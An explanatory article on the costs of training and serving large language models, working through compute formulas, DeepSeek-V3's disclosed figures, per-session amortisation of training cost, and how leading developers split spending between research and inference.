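# Training cost, serving cost and barriers to entry in large language models

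## What is paid for once, and what is paid for with every answer?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. During training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the developer can copy the model onto any number of chips. Running the finished model to answer someone is called inference, or serving.

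Training and inference use the same sort of chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia, but training is a fixed cost. The developer pays it once, and the amount is the same whether ten people or a hundred million later use the model. Inference is a marginal cost. Each additional answer requires computation, so the total bill grows with use.

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train. A developer with 100 million users has to recover $1 from each of them, on top of serving costs. A newcomer that spends the same amount on training and attracts 100,000 users has to recover $1,000 from each. A developer therefore needs many users to bring down its cost per use when its fixed cost is high. Economists define a barrier to entry in several ways, but under any of the definitions, judging whether the larger developer's advantage is enough to keep newcomers out starts with the sizes of the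 training and serving costs.

### Counting the operations

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. Computation is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications.

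The same paper introduced two approximations that people in the field still use for almost every cost estimate. One is that a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to process one token, because for each parameter the chip does one multiplication and adds the result to a running sum.

Training on a token takes more arithmetic than just running the model on it, because after the model makes its prediction, the chip has to work backwards through the network to find out how much each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass involves two calculations at every layer, one for the layer's inputs and one for its parameters, so it takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. For a model of N parameters, the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token and the backward pass about 4N, which makes 6N per training token, or 6ND for training on D tokens. *Beyond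 Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) describes 6N and 2N as the standard figures, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still derives the factor of 6 the same way.

The approximations leave out attention, the part of the network that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. Attention takes more work as the text gets longer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put attention at under 10% of the total for most models of that time, which handled a page or two of text at once. It matters more now that models handle longer texts. By Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, attention adds as much work as the 2N term when the number of tokens in the text is twelve times the network's width. For a network 8,000 numbers wide, that is about 96,000 tokens, a normal length for a coding agent working through a large project.

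Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, in which the network contains many blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released at the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For such models, N in both approximations is the number of active parameters. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) makes the same substitution when it estimates the energy behind published models. Activating only some of the parameters greatly reduces the computation needed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training DeepSeek-V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, including attention. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that uses all its parameters for every token, needs 2,448 billion.

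### From operations to dollars

Chips rent by the hour, so turning operations into money means working out how many a chip gets through in an hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for operations per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chip achieves in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from their own memory or from other chips, and because large clusters break down.

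The H800, the version of Nvidia's H100 that DeepSeek used, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 30% utilisation it performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 3,600 ≈ 1.07 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If an hour costs $2, 10¹⁸ operations cost about $1.87.

DeepSeek-V3 makes a good test, since DeepSeek disclosed both the inputs and the bill. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, 6ND comes to 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations. At the rate above, that is 3.1 million chip-hours and $6.15 million. DeepSeek in fact reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this main phase, or $5.33 million at $2 an hour, and $5.58 million once it added the shorter phases that followed. The estimate is about 15% too high, because DeepSeek ran its chips better than the 30% assumes. Running the formula backwards gives a utilisation of 35%. Zhao and colleagues measured 39%, and the difference is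 just the attention that 6ND leaves out: with 250 billion operations per token instead of 222 billion, the formula gives 39% too. (The $5.58 million excludes earlier research and experiments, and a final run like this one is usually a small part of what a model costs to develop.)

Few developers publish this much, so most estimates rest on assumed values. For runs on H800s, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Across these ranges, the highest cost is almost five times the lowest for the same number of operations. Utilisation is lower still in reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which the model writes many trial answers and the developer strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Writing answers uses chips inefficiently, for reasons that also apply to serving.

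Rental prices also change, and lately they have risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April 2026 that H100 rents had risen by 40% as demand exceeded supply. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October customers were paying $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At $2.74, DeepSeek's chip-hours would cost $7.6 million.

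Even so, DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At $1.87 per 10¹⁸ operations, that would cost roughly $940 million, and more if much of the run was reinforcement learning.

### Why writing an answer uses chips badly

By the 6N and 2N approximations, serving a token should cost a third as much as training on one. In practice, generating a token costs much more than that because of memory.

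A chip keeps the model's parameters in memory beside the processor and has to fetch them before using them. When the model reads a prompt, all the tokens are available at once, so the chip processes them together and uses each parameter it fetches for thousands of tokens. The model has to write its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip fetches the parameters again and does very little arithmetic with them. *FengHuang* (2025) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 model moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation when writing an answer as when reading a prompt.

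Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, reduces the simplest case, one chip and short texts, to two quantities. The time to produce a token is whichever of these is longer:

- memory time = size of the parameters in bytes ÷ memory speed
- arithmetic time = 2N × number of users ÷ chip speed

Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, takes up 16 billion bytes at the usual precision. An H100 chip fetches about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the parameters, which it must do for each token it generates. The arithmetic for one user takes 0.016 milliseconds, so a chip serving one user spends only about 0.3% of its time on arithmetic. If the chip costs $2 an hour, a million tokens cost $2.65.

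The remedy is batching, in which the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for one token of every user's answer before fetching the next. Memory time stays at 4.8 milliseconds, but many users now share it. At about 295 users, computing time equals memory time, and a million tokens cost just under one cent. Adding more users beyond that saves no more money and slows everyone's answers, so Erdil concludes that a provider does better to start a second copy of the model.

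Real systems fall well short of this ideal but follow the same pattern. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) measured PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, on 64 of Google's own chips. The chips reached 1% of their peak speed when writing answers with 4 requests in a batch, and 37% with 1,024. When reading prompts, they reached 39% with only 4 requests.

To avoid rereading the whole conversation for each new token, the system stores intermediate results for every token so far in a cache. As imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains, batching lets users share the parameters, but each user has a separate cache, which the chip must also fetch for every new token. Much recent design work aims to make the cache smaller. Zhao and colleagues report that it takes 70 kilobytes per token of conversation for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B.

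DeepSeek is again the best source for what all this does to costs. It published figures for one day of its own service in February 2025, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. They cover V3 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, both running on H800s. Since DeepSeek trained V3 on the same type of chip, its training and serving costs are directly comparable:

| Task | Operations per token (6N or 2N) | Tokens per second on 8 chips | Share of peak speed | Cost per million tokens at $2 a chip-hour |
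|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 222 billion | 12,300 | 35% | $0.36 |
| Reading prompts | 74 billion | 32,200 | 30% | $0.14 |
| Writing answers | 74 billion | 14,800 | 14% | $0.30 |

Writing a token takes a third of the arithmetic of training on one but costs more than four fifths as much, so each operation is two and a half times as expensive. Memory explains only part of this difference. The average answer drew on a conversation of about 5,000 tokens, and the 2N estimate of arithmetic omits the attention this required, so the chips used more than 14% of their capacity. The row for prompts counts only the tokens that DeepSeek processed afresh. The other 56% of the day's input repeated the beginning of an earlier request, so the system could load stored results from disk.

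Newer chips read and write tokens faster, but they still write more slowly than they read. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported that eight H100s could read 52,300 tokens a second or write 22,300. Later that year, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported 26,156 and 13,386 for a single GB200, Nvidia's next generation. Each chip wrote 4.8 times as much, partly because the newer setup stored numbers less precisely. But the closely related B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That was about three and a half times the October price of an H100, so most of the gain seems to go to whoever owns the chip.

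*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) argues that current chip design, which emphasizes raw arithmetic, is poorly suited to generating text. This mismatch matters more than it used to because reasoning models write long chains of working before they answer. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this multiplies the tokens written per question.

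### How many users does cheap serving need?

Batching makes the marginal cost depend on scale too. A developer with few users cannot fill its batches and pays more for every token, but the number of users needed is low. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled a rack of 72 GB200s running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) with a trillion parameters. Each request had 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer. Moving the data for a batch takes about 869 milliseconds plus half a millisecond per user, and the arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per user. The two times are equal at around 870 simultaneous users, where an answer costs nearly 600 times less than it would with one user on the rack. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, 130 users are enough to make the two times equal.

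Those figures assume hardware running at full speed. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs, the chips reached 65% of their full arithmetic speed but only 30% of their full memory speed, which would raise the threshold into the thousands. A common technique lowers it again by having a small, fast model draft several tokens ahead and the large model check them all at once.

A few thousand simultaneous requests is still a small number in this market. Epoch AI estimates that one such rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second, while Google processes 1.2 billion a second across its products, counting both prompts and answers. A service with enough traffic to fill a few racks can generate a token for close to what Google would pay on the same hardware, though a newcomer needs steady traffic to keep even one rack busy through the night, and a large company may well pay less for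 its chips. The training cost per user, by contrast, keeps falling with every user a developer adds.

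## How much of the training cost does each user session carry?

One person may ask a model a single question, and another may have it work on a piece of software all day. Call either exchange a session, and measure its size by the tokens the model processes. The average cost of a session is then

average cost = F/Q + c

where F is the one-time cost of the model, Q is the number of sessions it serves over its life, and c is the cost of serving one session. Accountants call this spreading of F over the sessions amortisation.

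A developer that charges only c per session never recovers F. To pay for the model, it has to earn the full average cost on a typical session.

The share of the training cost that each session carries depends on how long the model lasts as well as on how many people use it. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and serves a billion sessions a month. If it lasts two years, each session carries about 2 cents of the training cost. If a better model replaces it after six months, each carries more than 8 cents. The serving cost per session is the same in both cases. Developers now often release a successor within months, so a short life is a realistic worry.

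### When serving catches up with training

By the 6N and 2N approximations, training on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and serving T tokens takes 2NT. The two are equal when

2NT = 6ND, so T = 3D

Once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, serving has used as much compute as training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the same factor of three to compare the two.

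The result does not depend on model size, N. A model ten times as large, trained on the same text, costs ten times as much to train, but every token it serves also takes ten times as much arithmetic. Training on more text raises F but not c, so parity moves further away.

Parity in dollars comes earlier than parity in compute, because each operation costs more when a chip is writing answers. If the developer pays the same hourly price for both kinds of work, on the same type of chip, the formula becomes

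T = 3D × (utilisation in serving ÷ utilisation in training)

Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, in which the chips spend much of their time generating text. The midpoint, 12.5%, is half the 25% for the main phase of training. If serving has similar utilisation to reinforcement learning, dollar parity comes at 1.5D, half the compute figure. The hourly price of the chips doesn't affect this result unless it changes after training. When rents rise, as they did in 2026, serving costs more and parity comes even sooner.

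Dollar parity is also useful for comparing a small developer with a large one. At parity, the training cost per session, F/Q, equals the serving cost per session, c, so the small developer's average cost is 2c. A larger rival with the same F and c can't get its average cost below c, so it pays at least half as much per session as the smaller developer. At ten times as many sessions, the average cost is 1.1c, and further growth can reduce it by less than a tenth.

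### DeepSeek-V3 from start to finish

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed $2 an hour. The main phase took 2.664 million of those hours, or 180,000 for each trillion training tokens. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 hours, and post-training, which taught it to answer users well, took 5,000.

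If a model is trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, serving 44.4 trillion tokens takes as much compute as the training did. At 10,000 tokens a session, that is 4.44 billion sessions, and spreading the training cost across them adds about $0.0013 to each.

Ten thousand tokens is a reasonable size for a short session. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average answer from 150 to 400. Ten thousand tokens is therefore one or two typical requests.

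The serving cost is based on the day in February 2025 for which DeepSeek published figures. According to the news site The Decoder, DeepSeek's models received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens that day, on hardware that would cost $87,072 to rent. Because 56% of the input was loaded from storage, the chips processed about 434 billion tokens, at $0.20 per million. A 10,000-token session therefore cost about $0.0020 to serve.

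At that rate, the total serving cost equals the training cost after 27.8 trillion tokens, or 2.8 billion sessions. That token count is 1.9D, well short of 3D. The table shows what a session would have cost if V3's traffic had stayed at that day's level for its whole life.

| Life of the model | Sessions served | Training per session | Serving per session | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.3 billion | $0.0043 | $0.0020 | $0.0063 |
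| 64 days (dollar parity) | 2.8 billion | $0.0020 | $0.0020 | $0.0040 |
| 102 days (compute parity) | 4.4 billion | $0.0013 | $0.0020 | $0.0033 |
| 365 days | 15.8 billion | $0.0004 | $0.0020 | $0.0024 |

A session on a model that lasts a month costs more than two and a half times as much as on one that lasts a year. (The day's traffic also included R1, which makes use of V3's training but had further training that the $5.576 million doesn't cover.)

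Token totals that include stored input can be misleading. With stored input included, DeepSeek would have handled almost 50 trillion tokens in the 64 days to dollar parity. Comparing that total with the 44.4 trillion tokens for compute parity would wrongly suggest that dollar parity comes later.

The threshold for dollar parity also depends on the mix of reading and writing. V3 would reach it at about 40 trillion tokens if it only read and at under 19 trillion if it only wrote, because writing costs more than twice as much per token. Better serving software raises the threshold. LMSYS reduced the cost of writing to $0.20 per million tokens on H100s, compared with DeepSeek's $0.30, although it tested with shorter prompts than DeepSeek's users sent. At $0.20, a V3 that only wrote would reach dollar parity at 28 trillion tokens.

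The Decoder notes that DeepSeek moved chips to research and training when demand fell at night, so the $87,072 covers only the hardware that was serving users at the time. A company with no other use for its chips would also pay for them while they sat idle, so its c would be higher.

### What the $5.576 million leaves out

The main omission, which DeepSeek acknowledges in the technical report, is the cost of earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had already tested two of V3's main design features in its predecessor, V2, and the reported cost excludes that work. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, but the listed hours cover only V3's training, not the development of that model.

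DeepSeek's training cost figure is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price, although the report describes the machines as DeepSeek's own cluster. It is therefore not an amount DeepSeek paid. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of acquiring data.

The figure can still be correct, but it covers only the cost of renting the chips for this run, for someone who already knew exactly what to do. For the average cost of a session, F should include everything the developer had to spend to get the model. Suppose the full cost was ten times the reported one, about $56 million. Then 4.44 billion sessions would carry 1.3 cents each instead of 0.13 cents. Dollar parity would need 28 billion sessions, which would take 640 days at the traffic of that February day, compared with 64 days for the final run alone. How long the model stays in use therefore matters much more once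 F includes research.

### A bigger bill and a bigger audience

The next table gives F/Q for three values of F. The first is V3's reported cost. The second is about half the estimated $940 million cost of training Grok 4, and the third is large enough to cover a good deal of research as well.

| One-time cost | 100 million sessions | 10 billion sessions | 100 billion sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | $0.056 | $0.00056 | $0.00006 |
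| $500 million | $5.00 | $0.05 | $0.005 |
| $5 billion | $50.00 | $0.50 | $0.05 |

The training cost per session ranges from less than a hundredth of a cent to $50, and differences in the number of sessions account for as much of that range as differences in total training cost. A developer that spends $5 billion on training and serves 100 billion sessions has to recover 5 cents from each. A developer that spends almost 900 times less, $5.6 million, but serves only 100 million sessions has to recover 5.6 cents from each.

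The largest services could reach a hundred billion sessions. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users. If each user held ten sessions a month with the same model, that model would serve 100 billion sessions in ten months, and a $5 billion training bill would come to 50 cents per user per month. Google divides its traffic among several models, so no single model gets all of it.

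These amounts are harder to compare with the cost of serving a leading model, because the companies don't publish it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost about $30 per million written tokens, and Epoch AI guesses that serving takes up half the price. An answer of 1,000 tokens would then cost OpenAI 1.5 cents. If reading costs a little under half as much per token as writing, as it did for V3, a prompt of 8,000 tokens adds 5.5 cents, for a total of about 7 cents. At that rate, serving would cost as much as training after roughly 7 billion sessions for a $500 million model and 70 billion for a $5 billion one. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because the margin is a guess and the ratio comes from another company's model. Still, they suggest that serving costs can reach the level of training costs for a leading developer with a very large audience, while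 a developer with 100 million sessions would be far below that level.

Token totals support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's older comparison used a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, reaching V3's 44.4 trillion tokens would take 444 days. According to Rijo, Google's model APIs, through which other companies' software uses its models, were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026. That is about 46 trillion a day, so Google's outside customers alone now reach V3's total in about a day.

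Token totals are hard to convert into sessions. When Google announced in 2025 that it processed 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, The Decoder pointed out that the number mostly measures computing effort and grows faster than actual use. If Google counts stored input, as DeepSeek did, the total overstates computing effort too. A company-wide total also covers many models, each with its own training cost.

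### Reasoning models and agents

So far c has been small because the sessions were short, but reasoning models make it larger. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* cites tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor and cost 150 times as much on reasoning tasks.

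On V3's figures, a session that reads 9,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs about $0.0016 to serve. If the model writes 17,000 tokens instead, as a reasoning model might, serving the session costs $0.0064, four times as much, and the $0.0013 for training is only about a fifth of the serving cost. Aubakirova and colleagues found that reasoning models grew from a negligible share of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late that year.

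Coding agents use far more tokens than chats. An agent works in rounds: it reads files, runs a command, looks at the result and decides what to do next. Each round sends the entire history back through the model, so the total input grows quickly. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. A single task could take millions of tokens. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code with several turns, and 3,500 times as many as a coding question answered in a single response. The chats came from a 2023 collection, when prompts were shorter, so the gap with a present-day chat is probably smaller.

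A task might involve 2 million tokens, of which the model writes 20,000. Serving it with V3 would cost about 28 cents if the model processed everything afresh, or about 3 cents if nine tenths came from stored results and those were free. The real cost is between these figures, since storing and fetching the results also takes memory and time. When Bai and colleagues broke down the bill for one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stored input was the largest item in every phase of the work, despite its steep discount.

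The $0.0013 for training is trivial next to either figure, but it assumes 4.44 billion sessions, and no model is likely to serve that many tasks of this size. They would take 8.9 quadrillion tokens, more than a fifth of what all providers process in three months, according to an estimate that Epoch AI quotes. If V3 processed its 44.4 trillion tokens in tasks of 2 million each, it would serve only 22 million tasks, and each would carry 25 cents of the training cost. Long sessions therefore raise both the training cost and the serving cost per session. The split between the two depends on the total number of tokens and what each costs to process, regardless of how users divide them into sessions.

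For the same reason, far fewer users are needed to reach parity when they use agents. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. At that rate, a single company would use 44.4 trillion tokens in about three weeks, though Meta's total presumably includes a lot of stored input.

Agent use is also very uneven, which complicates any figure for the average session. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive run of a task typically used twice as many tokens as the cheapest run by the same model, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The differences between customers are larger still. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that OpenRouter accounts used a mean of 1.2 million tokens per active day, but a median of only about 79,000. Some of those accounts belong to businesses with many users. A developer that charges by the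 token recovers most of F from heavy users, and someone who asks a few questions a week pays very little of it.

### A model that few people use

OpenRouter handled 137 trillion tokens a week in early September 2026, twenty times as many as at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). Hundreds of models share that traffic, and most get little of it. If only three models like V3 split it evenly, each would reach compute parity in a week.

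Aubakirova and colleagues counted the tokens that each developer's open-weight models processed on the platform in the year to November 2025. DeepSeek had the most, with 14.37 trillion. Even with all its models combined, that is about a third of the tokens V3 would need to reach compute parity. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, had 0.92 trillion.

These figures count only tokens sent through OpenRouter. DeepSeek's own service handled as many tokens in 19 days as OpenRouter sent to DeepSeek's models all year, and Moonshot also has its own service. But 0.92 trillion tokens is a reasonable estimate of what a newcomer might get if it had no popular app and relied on a marketplace like OpenRouter. That is 92 million sessions of 10,000 tokens.

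V3's training bill would add 6 cents to each of those sessions, thirty times the cost of serving it. The average cost per session would be 26 times that of a developer with the same model and a year of DeepSeek's traffic. A paying customer might still accept 6 cents for a model that did something better than the alternatives. A $500 million training bill spread over the same 92 million sessions would add $5.43 to each, for an exchange about as long as one or two ordinary requests.

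## How do developers divide their compute between training, other research and serving?

The figures of $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $940 million for Grok 4 each cover the final training run, which produces the released model. The computing a developer does before that run usually costs several times as much, but splitting compute into just training and inference hides it.

Research compute includes final training runs and all other research and development. Much of the compute outside the final runs goes to experiments. Researchers train small models to compare designs, data and training methods, then repeat the promising experiments at larger sizes to see whether the gains hold. Before a big run, a developer may do trial runs, called derisking runs, to catch problems while they are still cheap to fix. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic data, which is text for training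 new models. Some compute goes to basic research, and some to full models that are never released. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the example of Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta trained on 32,000 H100s but never released. It was the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025.

### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, $5 billion of it on research and just under $2 billion on inference. The final training runs for its released models cost about $500 million, a tenth of the research compute.

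The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, as reported by The Information and The New York Times. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading its research compute over several years, so the $1 billion was only the part charged to 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, which doubles the research figure to $2 billion. A three-year schedule would make it $3 billion and bring the total for training and research to $6 billion. The documents' figures also included projections for the last quarter of the year.

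Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separated training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two. Final runs made up less than half of the $3 billion for training, if the $500 million estimate for those runs is even roughly right.

Epoch AI reached that estimate by estimating the cost of each model that OpenAI released or announced from the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive. Satellite images and other evidence about the data centre suggested 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. With 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $375 million, or most of the total. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it to dollars. GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $19 million to $94 million at the $1.87 per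 10¹⁸ operations worked out earlier.

The GPT-4.5 figure could be far off. If every input were at the top of its range, the run would have cost $1.2 billion. Even then, final runs would make up only about a quarter of OpenAI's research compute.

The inference figure leaves out what Microsoft spent to serve OpenAI's models. Microsoft licensed the models for its own products, such as the Copilot assistant, and for customers of its Azure cloud service, and it paid for the chips that served them. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue from these products and none of the computing cost. Epoch AI's high estimate is that this serving took 25% as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. If that was true in 2024 and the chips cost the same, including it would add as much as $1.7 billion to inference spending and raise inference from 26% of the total to about 41%.

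### Two companies that had to publish their spending

The 2024 OpenAI figures were leaked and cover only one company in one year. Better data came in January 2026, when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending on research compute. Both also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final training runs and compare it with that spending.

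| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the other two developers, but final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending at all three.

A company pays for a model some months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models released one quarter later. They compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in calendar 2025, and Z.ai's spending in the year to June 2025 with the models it released from October 2024 to September 2025. The one-quarter gap is a rule of thumb, and when spending grows quickly, a longer or shorter gap would change the shares.

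They then ran a simulation with 50,000 draws. Each draw picked a utilisation, a price per chip-hour and, for models whose developers had disclosed too little, a number of operations. Every model in a draw shared the same utilisation and price, because they reasoned that these depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors in these two values therefore don't cancel out across models, since chips that were cheaper than assumed would have lowered the cost of every model.

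The resulting error bars are wide, especially for MiniMax. About 40% of its final-run spending went on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final-run share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo, but it makes the difference between MiniMax and the other two look much less certain.

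There are also smaller doubts about these estimates. Z.ai's $216 million covers only fees to outside computing providers and leaves out its own hardware, so its true share for final runs may be below 12.3%. For MiniMax, Epoch AI elsewhere gives $142 million for the nine months to September 2025, almost the same as Denain and Wu's figure for twelve months. If the nine-month figure is right, a full year cost more and the share for final runs was lower. Denain and Wu's article also assumes two different utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make that phase of training two to five times as expensive, which would raise the share for final runs only for models with a lot of reinforcement learning.

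The shares also measure dollars rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers work out what to try next. Suppose that final runs take 10% of the money, and that other research takes the rest but gets half as many operations from each dollar. Final runs would then account for 18% of the operations. Anyone estimating a developer's spending from its total operations, or the reverse, has to allow for this difference.

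Denain and Wu expected companies that trail the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can learn from the leaders which experiments to skip. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

### Is serving taking over?

Press reports allow a similar estimate for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025 and that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was 40%. At that margin, serving cost 60% of its $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI treats the $4.1 billion as research compute and the $2.7 billion as inference, for a total of $6.8 billion.

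Anthropic's draft prospectus later put its compute and infrastructure costs at $7.33 billion for 2025, three times the 2024 figure, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which relays reporting by Reuters. The press estimate was therefore about 7% too low, or less if some of the infrastructure wasn't compute. The prospectus total isn't broken down, but inference took 37% of it if the $0.5 billion missing from the press estimate was all research, and 44% if it was all inference.

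The most recent figures for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September. The explorer estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use, expressed as the number of H100 chips with the same rated performance. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab just under 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about 615,000. The estimate for OpenAI is based on the company's disclosures of how much power its chips draw. A second estimate, based on its cloud spending, is close to the first at 1.64 million.

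OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, up from $6.8 billion the year before. About half of the 2025 spending went to research.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
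| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The two smaller companies spent most of their compute budgets on research because they had few customers to serve. Z.ai's revenue in those six months was only $27 million.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute figures also cover different things. Anthropic pays for the computing when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Epoch AI estimates that this is roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. OpenAI didn't pay for the equivalent computing at Microsoft. If this computing is excluded for both companies, inference was about a third of Anthropic's compute in 2025 and half of OpenAI's.

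Inference takes up a growing share of OpenAI's compute. The company's inference spending grew more than fourfold between 2024 and 2025, while its research compute grew by about 60%. At Anthropic, inference's share seems to have fallen, even though more people use these models every year and reasoning models and agents use more tokens per person.

Anthropic's cost of revenue was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If the cost of revenue was all compute, serving took 27% of that expense.

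Anthropic's cost of revenue rose 135% to $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, so it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Quarterly figures in Parekh (2026), in *AI*, imply that compute and infrastructure cost the company about $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025. Serving therefore took about 44% of that total. Over the following year, serving costs grew less than 2.5-fold, while the rest of the compute bill grew about fivefold.

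I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

Cost of revenue can include items other than compute, and a company may record the cost of serving free users elsewhere. But the fall from 44% to 27% is large enough that it probably reflects a real shift towards research.

Kahn describes another line in the filing, $9.7 billion for research and development, as computing and infrastructure. Not all of it can be, because it is more than Anthropic's whole compute bill. The two lines total $12.1 billion, and at least $3.2 billion of that must have gone on other things, such as salaries.

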